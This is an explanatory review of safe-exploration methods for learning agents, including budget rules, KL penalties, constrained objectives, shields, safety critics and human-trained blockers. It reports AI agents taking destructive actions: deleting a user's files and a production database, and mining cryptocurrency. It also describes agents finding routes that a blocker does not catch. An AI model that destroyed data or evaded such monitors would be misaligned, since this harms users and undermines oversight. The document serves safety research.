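Other developers have moved towards learning from users but have published less about the results. Aigazine, a news site, reported in 2026 that the developer of the language model Grok 4.20 collected user feedback, trained the model on it and checked the changes with A/B tests in a weekly cycle. Cursor later trained another model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between programmers and agents. Training on stored interactions is not live exploration, so Grok 4.5 may not be a live learner in the way Composer is.

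None of the cases described here includes a death or mass harm that anyone has traced to exploration by a live learner. This is weak evidence that live exploration is safe, partly because the clearest live learners match drivers with riders and suggest code. Serious harm is also hard to attribute to a single decision by such a system. Some of the hundreds of millions of Lyft trips will have ended in serious crashes, but it is hard to tell whether a different match would have prevented any particular one. Comparing crash rates with the learner on and off could reveal a large effect, but the published results do not include that comparison.

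A record with no known catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety when people are less likely to notice a catastrophe. Suppose a system has made 300 million independent decisions with no known catastrophe. If staff would have noticed every catastrophe, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100 million. If they would have noticed only one in a hundred, the limit rises to one in a million, which allows for as many as 300 catastrophes so far. In practice, decisions made by a shared policy are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A low catastrophe rate in driver matching is also almost no evidence about the rate for an agent that can delete backups.

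The sources also make systems difficult to compare. Most of the figures for Lyft, Cursor, OpenAI and ROME come from the developers, who chose what to measure and publish. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, so it can contain only incidents that someone noticed and submitted. It also doesn't count decisions that ended without harm, and researchers would need that count to calculate an incident rate.

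To attribute a harm to exploration, an investigator would need to know which version of the policy acted, how likely that version was to take the harmful action, and what it would otherwise have done. Frequent updates make this harder. A company that found a security flaw in month-old code from Composer would have to identify which of as many as 144 versions wrote it, and then work out whether that version wrote the flaw by chance or would have written it nearly every time.

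## Starting from a safe policy and departing from it slowly

A live learner has the least data on its first day, so its early risk depends largely on its starting policy. If the server agent began by choosing among its ten operations at random, it would delete files about 144 times that day, compared with about twice if it began by copying engineers who delete files twice a day. Most of the copied deletions would also occur in situations where the engineers considered deletion safe.

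Developers can start with a controller that already runs the system, a policy trained to imitate people, or a pretrained language model. An existing controller's failures are well known, but only in situations it has already encountered. A policy trained by imitation can drift into situations that the people it imitates never encountered, where its errors compound. A pretrained model's training text covers far more situations, but the model has no track record on these particular servers. The chosen policy becomes the baseline, and the learner needs a rule for how far it may depart from that baseline.

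### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue. Their rule for a bandit problem requires that after every round t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × the baseline's average reward

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget.

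Suppose the baseline earns 1 point per round, no action earns less than 0 on average, and α = 0.05. Each baseline round adds 0.05 points to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.95. After 100 baseline rounds the budget is 5 points, which is enough for five trials that earn nothing and leaves 0.25. The learner then needs 14 more baseline rounds before it can run a sixth.

The learner doesn't know in advance what a trial will earn, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, works with cautious estimates. In each round it does the following:

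1. For each alternative, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true average reward. The range narrows with more trials, and its lower end never goes below 0.
2. It picks out the action with the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB does.
3. It works out what the budget would be after that action, counting every trial of an alternative, past or proposed, at the lower end of its range.
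4. It takes the action if the budget would not be negative. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

When an alternative performs well, the lower end of its range rises, so its past trials count for more and the learner can explore more freely.

This caution adds little regret in the long run. A simpler method would play only the baseline until the budget covered everything ordinary UCB could lose, then switch to it. With ten alternatives, a million rounds, α = 0.05 and a baseline with a mean reward of 0.5, that method's regret bound is about 126,000 points, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound for Conservative UCB is about 3,600, of which the constraint accounts for only 400. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

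The guarantee fails if an action can lose far more than the designer assumed. Suppose an untried action would lose 1,000 points, but the algorithm assumes it will earn 0. With a budget of 5, the algorithm allows the trial, and the budget drops to about −996. The learner then needs almost 20,000 baseline rounds to recover. If the designer lowered the assumed minimum to −1,000, the learner would have to play 20,019 baseline rounds before the trial, but it could then try the action because its budget would cover the loss. That may be acceptable if the loss is revenue, but saved reward can't replace the only copy of a clinic's records.

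A constraint on average reward can also permit an action that rarely causes a disaster. An action that usually earns 1.1 points but loses 1,000 once in 100,000 rounds still averages about 1.09, so the rule lets the learner prefer it to the baseline forever. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, which would count such a loss, but only after it had happened.

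### When a trial changes what comes next

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the budget rule to problems where the situation changes every round, but it still assumes that the learner's choices don't affect later situations. On real servers, those choices do affect what happens later, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. For example, if the server agent has moved all traffic to a site with too few machines, the engineers' usual routine may perform badly for hours because it starts from a state the engineers would not have created.

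*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) requires the combined expected reward of all the policies the learner has run so far to stay above (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned from the same starting point. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates the environment with margins of error and finds the policy that has the highest reward under favourable estimates. It then recalculates that policy's reward under unfavourable estimates and runs the baseline instead if the constraint might be violated.

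The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the environment is ergodic, meaning every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. An ergodic environment has no traps, so the theorem does not cover the worst losses a server agent could cause.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that measures harm separately from reward. It starts with a cautious policy and a limit on the expected harm in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10 and harm of 6 so far, the learner may take an action with an estimated further harm of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

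The exploring policy practises in a learned model of the environment. Each practice run ends where the cautious policy would take over, which encourages the learner to find good routes that don't need the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost very probably stays within the limit in every episode, and their method, SOOPER, also worked on real hardware. The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe and the model's margins of error to be accurate. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost. A catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of happening adds 1 to the expected cost, well within a limit of 10.

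### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Another approach is to allow a change only where the records contain enough evidence for it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents this method, called SPIBB, for learning from a fixed set of records. If an action has fewer than a threshold number of records in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability for it. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

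Suppose the server agent has 100 records of overloads, the threshold is 20, and renting a machine looks better than restarting the service:

| Operation | Records | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Rent a machine | 30 | 30% | 80% |
| Shift traffic | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| Delete old files | 5 | 5% | 5% |

SPIBB keeps the baseline's risks wherever the data are thin. After five deletions that happened to go well, the agent can't start deleting more files, but it can't stop deleting them either. A variant lets the new policy take actions with little data less often than the baseline does, but never more often. This variant has no safety proof, though it was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

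Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated datasets from a small grid world. An ordinary learner beat the baseline on average, but some of its policies were catastrophic, even when the datasets were large. Because the baseline rarely took some moves, they appeared only once or twice in the data, and one lucky result could make such a move look excellent. The SPIBB variant beat the baseline even on average over its worst 1 per cent of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with neural networks, an ordinary DQN's worst 10 per cent of runs got the lowest possible score, while SPIBB's worst runs beat the baseline's when the threshold was 8 or more.

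Such thresholds are far too low for the formal guarantee. The formula behind SPIBB requires about 8 million records of every move in every square to come within 0.1 of the best policy with 95 per cent confidence, given the grid's 25 squares and four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the guarantee needs substantial data and presents SPIBB with a chosen threshold as the practical alternative.

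In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) bring safe policy improvement to online learning with neural networks. Their method keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and they prove that under certain conditions expected reward never falls from one update to the next. However, expected reward can rise while a rare disaster becomes more likely. On 57 Atari games, the method did as well as or better than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

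### Penalties for moving away

Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it, the learner maximises

expected reward − β × average of Σ π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

where the average runs over the states the new policy π visits. The quantity after β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It grows quickly when the new policy favours actions that the old one almost never took.

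A new policy can have a small average divergence from the starting policy and still be ruinous. Suppose the disk is full at one in 10,000 decisions, and the starting policy then deletes the last backup with probability one in a million. The new policy always deletes the backup when the disk is full and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is about 13.8 nats when the disk is full and zero the rest of the time, so the average is 0.0014 nats per decision. At one decision a minute, the new policy would delete the last backup about once a week.

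The penalty is also weak against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues. If the reward function mistakenly gives a million points for an outcome, raising that outcome's probability from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds 100 points to the average reward but only about 0.002 nats to the divergence.

A limit on KL divergence rules out any action to which the starting policy assigns zero probability, because a policy that sometimes takes such an action has infinite divergence. But imitations of people rarely assign any action zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a learner can exploit this. An ideal Bayesian imitator must allow for the possibility that people act as recorded until some new event, then do something completely different. If describing that switch takes 10 extra bits, the possibility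 keeps about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary explanation until the event happens, because no earlier record contradicts it. A learner can therefore switch to the strange behaviour after the event while adding about 7 nats to its total KL divergence. More records of ordinary behaviour do little to increase this amount.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related effect with the language model Mixtral. An agent playing a teacher earned reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully, and it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent used much of this limit early to switch to silence. The student then went silent too, which the reward function scored as neutral, at half the maximum. A language model judge preferred the original teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the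 share of empty replies was at least as high, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The silent teacher is only an annoyance, and no current model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, but the experiment shows that a learner can move far from human behaviour within a tight limit. Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, would be worse. A limit of 0.01 would let the learner delete the last backup with 1 per cent probability, even if the trusted policy never did.

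### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that avoids novel disasters without needing a list of them. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions, and updates them as evidence arrives. At each step, it collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any model in this set and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

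Suppose the server agent gives 90 per cent probability to a model in which clearing an archive is harmless and worth 0.8, and 7 per cent to one in which the archive is the only backup and clearing it is worth 0. Renting a machine is worth 0.6 in both. With β = 0.95 the set includes both models, so the agent rents a machine. An agent that maximised expected reward would clear the archive. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would also clear it, because its set would contain only the first model.

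Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It decides when to do this by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

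Their main safety result concerns "unprecedented events", which are events that have never happened, such as the deletion of the last backup. For any such event, if β is large enough, the agent very probably never causes it for the first time, although the mentor might. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can favor the true one over it. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, the worst-case value of causing the event is always zero. A dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in a bad policy through similar untested pessimism, but here the pessimism prevents the agent from causing the event.

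The designers don't have to describe or even think of the event, but β may have to be extremely close to 1. The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the fearful model's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent takes a β of at least 0.9999999. A long period of watching the mentor first could raise w and make this easier.

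The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, that the event is simple enough for those models to detect, and that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The protection for a particular event ends once it has happened, so if an engineer has ever deleted a last backup, the theorem no longer rules out the agent deleting another. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent leaves it to its mentor to cause those for the first time too.

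No computer could run this agent with a rich set of models, because it would have to update the probabilities of infinitely many models and compare every policy in each of the selected ones. Cohen and Hutter suggest that simpler approximations might keep some of the benefits, but their proofs do not cover such approximations. The performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

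### What a pretrained model knows about danger

A pretrained language model is a practical source of the prior knowledge these agents need. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that how efficiently a learner can explore depends on how well its base model already covers good responses. Pretraining data also includes many warnings about destructive commands, but ROME mined cryptocurrency despite starting from a language model.

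In experiments, models often fail to act on what they know about risks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 cases in which agents had taken risky actions with simulated tools. Every model recognised more than 98 per cent of the risks when asked about them in general terms, and 60 to 88 per cent when shown the full record. When placed in the same situation just before the risky step, the models acted safely in only 5 to 26 per cent of cases. These rates would be higher on ordinary tasks, because every case came from a run that had gone wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in the more capable models.

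Research on the inner workings of models suggests one reason. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found cases where three open-weight models correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. They then changed the models' internal activity to strengthen that judgement. At every strength tested, this shifted the preference for the forbidden action less than 11 per cent as much as changes aimed directly at the choice of action.

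Training can target destructive behaviour directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. It scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for its predecessor.

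Later models still destroyed data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects users' reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted nearly every file on one person's Mac during a cleanup and destroyed another user's production database. In all the reported cases, the model had full access and no sandbox. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that better training alone can't solve this problem, because the harm depends on what the user has authorised, which isn't in the model's input. Training may teach a model that deleting databases is dangerous, but not whether a particular database is a disposable test copy.

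Further learning can also weaken the caution a model starts with. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder a memory of strategies from earlier programming tasks. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although its parameters stayed fixed. In separate tests, models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became gradually less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that experience from harmless tasks alone made agents less safe in high-stakes ones. *SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of this kind did not rule out chance or other causes for individual failures. Even so, developers can't assume that a system learning from live data will stay as cautious as the model it started from.

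### When caution prevents learning

A starting policy can also vary its actions so little that the learner never improves on it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested imitation policies whose typical action achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance. As these policies varied less around that action, the KL penalty for trying anything else became very large. Training became unstable, and learning slowed or stopped. SPIBB has a similar limit, because it never tries an action that the baseline never takes.

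Under budget rules, the delay caused by caution depends mainly on the worst loss the designer allows for. Suppose the server agent wants to try 1,000 new actions once each, with α = 0.05, a baseline that earns 1 point and one decision a minute. If no action can earn less than 0, building up enough budget for all the trials and running them takes two weeks. If any of them might lose 1,000 points, it takes 38 years. If engineers can show in advance that most of the actions cannot cause such a loss, the agent avoids nearly all of that delay.

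## Blocking dangerous actions before they are carried out

A reward budget treats harm and reward as one currency, so good results can pay for a disaster. Many researchers instead give harm its own score and its own limit. Their standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds a cost for each action to the ordinary MDP. The learner looks for the policy that achieves

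maximum J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward of an episode, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. No amount of extra reward can justify an expected cost above d.

The limit applies to an average, so it does not bound the worst case. If each destroyed backup has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that meets the limit exactly will destroy about 100 backups in 10,000 episodes. It could destroy one backup in 1 per cent of episodes or 100 at once in 0.01 per cent of them, because both have the same average cost.

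*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the cost limit d to zero where the agent must never enter an unsafe state. If costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability, so there is no need to pick an arbitrary "acceptable risk". Zero is a clear target for the final policy, but learners differ in how much violation they need to reach it. *SB-TRPO* puts the necessary cost at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on some simpler ones.

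Many CMDP methods exceed their limits during training because they react only to costs that have already occurred. The common primal-dual method turns the limit into a price λ and trains the policy to maximise

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

After each batch of episodes, the training code raises the penalty λ if the measured cost was above the limit d and lowers it if the cost was below. Suppose the cost is the number of disasters per episode and d = 0.01. A risky policy earns 2 points more per episode than a safe one but causes 0.11 disasters per episode, while the safe one causes none. Training favours the risky policy until λ passes 2/0.11, or about 18.2. If λ starts at zero and changes by ten times the difference between the cost and d, it rises by 1 per batch and takes 19 batches to pass that point. With 100 episodes in each batch, the learner causes about 209 disasters before training favours the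 safe policy. λ then falls by 0.1 per batch, and after nine batches training favours the risky policy again.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy tried during training within the cost limit. It adds a log barrier to the objective, a term like log(d − J_c) that falls towards minus infinity as the cost J_c approaches the limit d. It also allows for errors in its estimates and adapts the size of each update so that no single update takes the policy past the limit. In a test on a language model, the method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual learner became more helpful by exceeding the limit along the way. The barrier is undefined outside the limit, so training has to begin with a policy that already meets it.

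### A safety layer

A stricter approach checks each action just before the system carries it out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed such a check for physical systems like data-centre cooling, where a temperature or pressure must stay below a threshold. Their "safety layer" sits between the policy and the equipment. It relies on a linear model of the next reading:

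next reading ≈ c + g·a

where c is the present reading, a is the action and g is the slope, which a small neural network estimates from the current state. If the predicted reading exceeds the limit C, the layer picks the closest action that brings it back to C. For an action that is a single number, the formula is

corrected action = a − g × max(0, (c + g·a − C)/g²)

Suppose the temperature reading is 0.8 on a scale where the limit is 1, the slope is 0.5, and the policy proposes to turn the cooling down by 1 unit. The predicted reading is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. Dividing 0.3 by the square of the slope, 0.25, gives 1.2, so the corrected action is 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. With this smaller change, the predicted reading is exactly 1.

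The same formula works for actions made up of several numbers, with g as a vector, but it handles only one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues assume that no two limits bind at once, which is reasonable for an object that is near only one wall at a time.

The researchers tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to follow a target inside a bounded region and two with a spaceship that had to avoid walls. In ten training runs per task, the learner with the layer never broke a limit. Learners penalized for approaching the boundary kept breaking limits at every margin tried. The layer also sped up learning, because a crash ended the episode and the protected learner never crashed.

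This record of zero violations excludes the earlier phase in which the researchers collected data to train the slope model. They ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end at the boundary. That is harmless in a simulator, but on real equipment the data would have to come from old logs or from trials with a cautious controller ready to take over.

The layer also depends on an accurate slope. If the true slope in the example is 0.8, the corrected action of 0.4 takes the reading to 1.12. Setting the layer's limit at 0.9 would cut the action to 0.2 and keep the true reading at 0.96. Dalal and colleagues included a margin like this in all four tasks. They also found that a slope model with lower prediction error could make a worse safety layer if its training data came from less varied actions.

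This method suits temperature control because temperature changes smoothly and the next action can usually correct it. It is less suited to deleting a file, which either happens or doesn't, and whose consequences may appear a day later.

### Shields and what a proof must know

A shield can handle such actions if someone can state which ones are safe in each situation. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by how they change the agent's choice:

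| Type | What the shield does | Example on the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses | The policy would delete files with probability 50%, rent a machine with 30% and restart with 20%. Without deletion, it rents with 60% and restarts with 40%. |
| Replacement | Swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, either a fixed fallback or a random pick | The policy chooses deletion, and the shield rents a machine. |
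| Projection | Moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one | The policy sends 80% of traffic to a site that can take 60%, and the shield sends 60%. |

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is a form of projection, but Krasowski and colleagues class its protection as probabilistic because its model is learned from data. They call a shield "provably safe" only if its guarantee holds for every possible outcome, both during and after learning.

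Such a proof has to cover more than the next state. Suppose a server has 50 GB of free disk space, its logs can grow by up to 2 GB a minute, and attaching another disk takes ten minutes. An operation that writes 40 GB would leave 10 GB free, but the logs could need 20 GB before the new disk is ready, so the shield must block the operation. The system stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe state and every permitted action leads only to states that still offer a safe action.

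The designer therefore needs to know which states are harmful, everything the environment might do in response to an action, and at least one way to stay safe starting from each permitted state. The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it includes every response that matters for safety. If the model assumes that logs grow more slowly but they can grow by 5 GB a minute, the proof remains valid for the model while the real disk fills up. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that hard guarantees are not available where no adequate model exists. Designers often also weaken the specification, for example by ignoring crashes that a self-driving car could not have avoided because another driver caused them.

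Calculating the safe states can be hard even with a perfect model. One general technique, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Other techniques can handle more variables but restrict the shapes of the sets they use more tightly.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three types on a simulated pendulum and a small simulated aircraft, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Shielded learners never broke the limits, while unshielded ones kept breaking them even after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the aircraft task.

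A shield also complicates on-policy learning, because the action carried out may not be the one the policy chose. Suppose the policy proposes deleting files, the shield rents a machine instead, and the result earns 5 points. If the training code credits those points to deletion, the policy will propose deletion more often and become dependent on the shield. In the aircraft test, subtracting a penalty whenever the shield intervened reduced the number of interventions and raised the average reward above that of the unshielded learners.

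### Critics that learn what is dangerous

Where nobody can write down a model, a system can learn to estimate danger from examples. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a "safety critic", a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

risk now = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk at the next step

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If a proposed action's risk is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and chooses actions only to reduce the risk.

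With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a disaster that is certain to happen in 100 steps counts as a risk of only 0.6 per cent, so a threshold of 10 per cent would let the agent continue towards it.

In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next-best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles, the improvement was threefold. The protected learners still had violations, however. The critic and the recovery policy also need examples of violations before live learning starts. People can stage these under supervision. In a task of pulling a block out of a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but results worsened significantly with fewer.

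In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found the same pattern in a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. One learned safety policy made no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst made more than 25. Just before a typical failure, several copies of the critic disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those situations.

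*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that deliberately overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions. It reverses the pessimistic training of conservative Q-learning, so that training raises the estimated probability of failure for actions that the policy favours but the records rarely contain. The agent samples up to 100 candidate actions, looking for one below the risk threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky candidate anyway. In simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

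The best recent result on real equipment comes from SOOPER, which hands control to a cautious policy when its estimate of harm reaches a limit. Wendl and colleagues used it to train a remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a policy from a simulator. After learning on the real track, it earned roughly twice as much reward as that policy, and the measured harm stayed within the limit throughout training in all five runs. SOOPER also stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks where the starting policy had learned under different physics.

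The car returned to a starting position after each attempt, and the limit applied to total expected cost. An agent on a live server would need to learn without resets and would need limits on particular states that hold with high probability, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as open problems.

### Expanding from what is known to be safe

Another approach starts from a few actions that engineers know to be safe and gradually adds similar ones. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. It assumes that the result f changes by at most L per unit of distance between two actions. If a tested action x has a result of at least ℓ(x), and results below h are unsafe, another action x′ is safe when

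ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose engineers are tuning the share of memory that a server uses as a cache, and the server's performance score must never drop below 4. At 40 per cent, the score is at least 10, and each percentage point can change it by at most 0.5. All settings between 28 and 52 per cent are therefore safe to try. If a test at 52 per cent gives a score of at least 9, the safe range extends to 62 per cent.

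SafeOpt tests only settings within the safe range that might be the best or might extend that range, and it picks the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and gets close to the best result it can reach safely. However, it can't cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. If scores fall well below 4 between 65 and 80 per cent and peak at 90, it will never find the peak.

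Sui and colleagues evaluated SafeOpt on movie recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle several safety limits at once when tuning robots. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the idea to environments with random outcomes, and adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can also return safely from it.

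Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) that SafeOpt's guarantee often doesn't hold in practice. The proof needs a valid margin of error around each prediction, but every earlier implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually two standard deviations. Their simulations showed that true values can fall outside these rule-of-thumb margins. Computing a valid margin requires a bound on the unknown function's complexity, which engineers currently have no way to get. They propose a version whose safety depends only on L, the limit on how fast the function can change, and a limit on measurement noise. An engineer may know both for a valve or a motor. Shell commands have no useful L, because one folder can hold temporary files while another with a nearly identical name holds the only copy of a customer's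 data.

### A person who watches every frame

People can recognise many dangers that they could not define in advance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn to block dangerous actions by copying a person. They chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

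Each experiment had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game while a new agent learned to play. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, at the price of some false alarms.
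3. The blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

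The researchers also tested agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them.

In Pong, the cause was forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had described. With the blocker still in place, a trained agent attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while it continued to learn. It attempted 3 per 1,000 when its parameters were frozen, and none when it also always took its most probable action. When it always took its most probable action but kept learning, the rate was 79 per 1,000. During continued learning, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that keeps learning after deployment therefore needs its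 blocker permanently, even after a long period of good behaviour.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents not used in its training, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes. An early Road Runner blocker was less robust. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the easy first level, which can earn more points than moving on. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die, by running along the top of the screen and waiting in the corner for the Coyote. The blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger in that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

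Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour for such a blocker as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human labour came to 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The total was small because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that has learned to avoid them makes only about one attempt per 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous place, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all. A developer who starts with a competent, cautious policy therefore needs much more human labour to train a blocker, unless staff stage the dangerous situations.

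### What blockers miss

A shield or blocker can stop only dangers that its designers described or that resemble its training examples. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, real projects can often avoid catastrophic exploration by hard-coding rules against it, but anticipating every failure becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous and their tasks more complex. A rule against deleting backups would not have stopped ROME from mining cryptocurrency. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks harmful commands that nobody thought of. However, it blocks some useful commands too, and a permitted command can still do harm in an unexpected situation.

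Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. Suppose the server agent starts keeping backups for one day instead of 30 to save space. The next day, it pauses the backup job because it is slowing the database. Two days later, it deletes a table that no program has used for a month. An engineer might approve any one of these steps, but together they leave no copy of the table. A blocker that checks one action at a time would allow the first two, and it would stop the third only if its input included the state of the backups.

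For their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the agent may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and a person would need to understand the game well to block that mistake.

Finally, a blocker's error rate on past data is a poor predictor of its error rate on a policy that keeps changing. Suppose a blocker misses one in 1,000 of the harmful commands in its test set. If the commands it catches earn penalties and one that it misses earns a reward, training makes the missed command more common, even if the agent has no information about the blocker. Eventually, the blocker could miss most of the harmful commands that the agent proposes.

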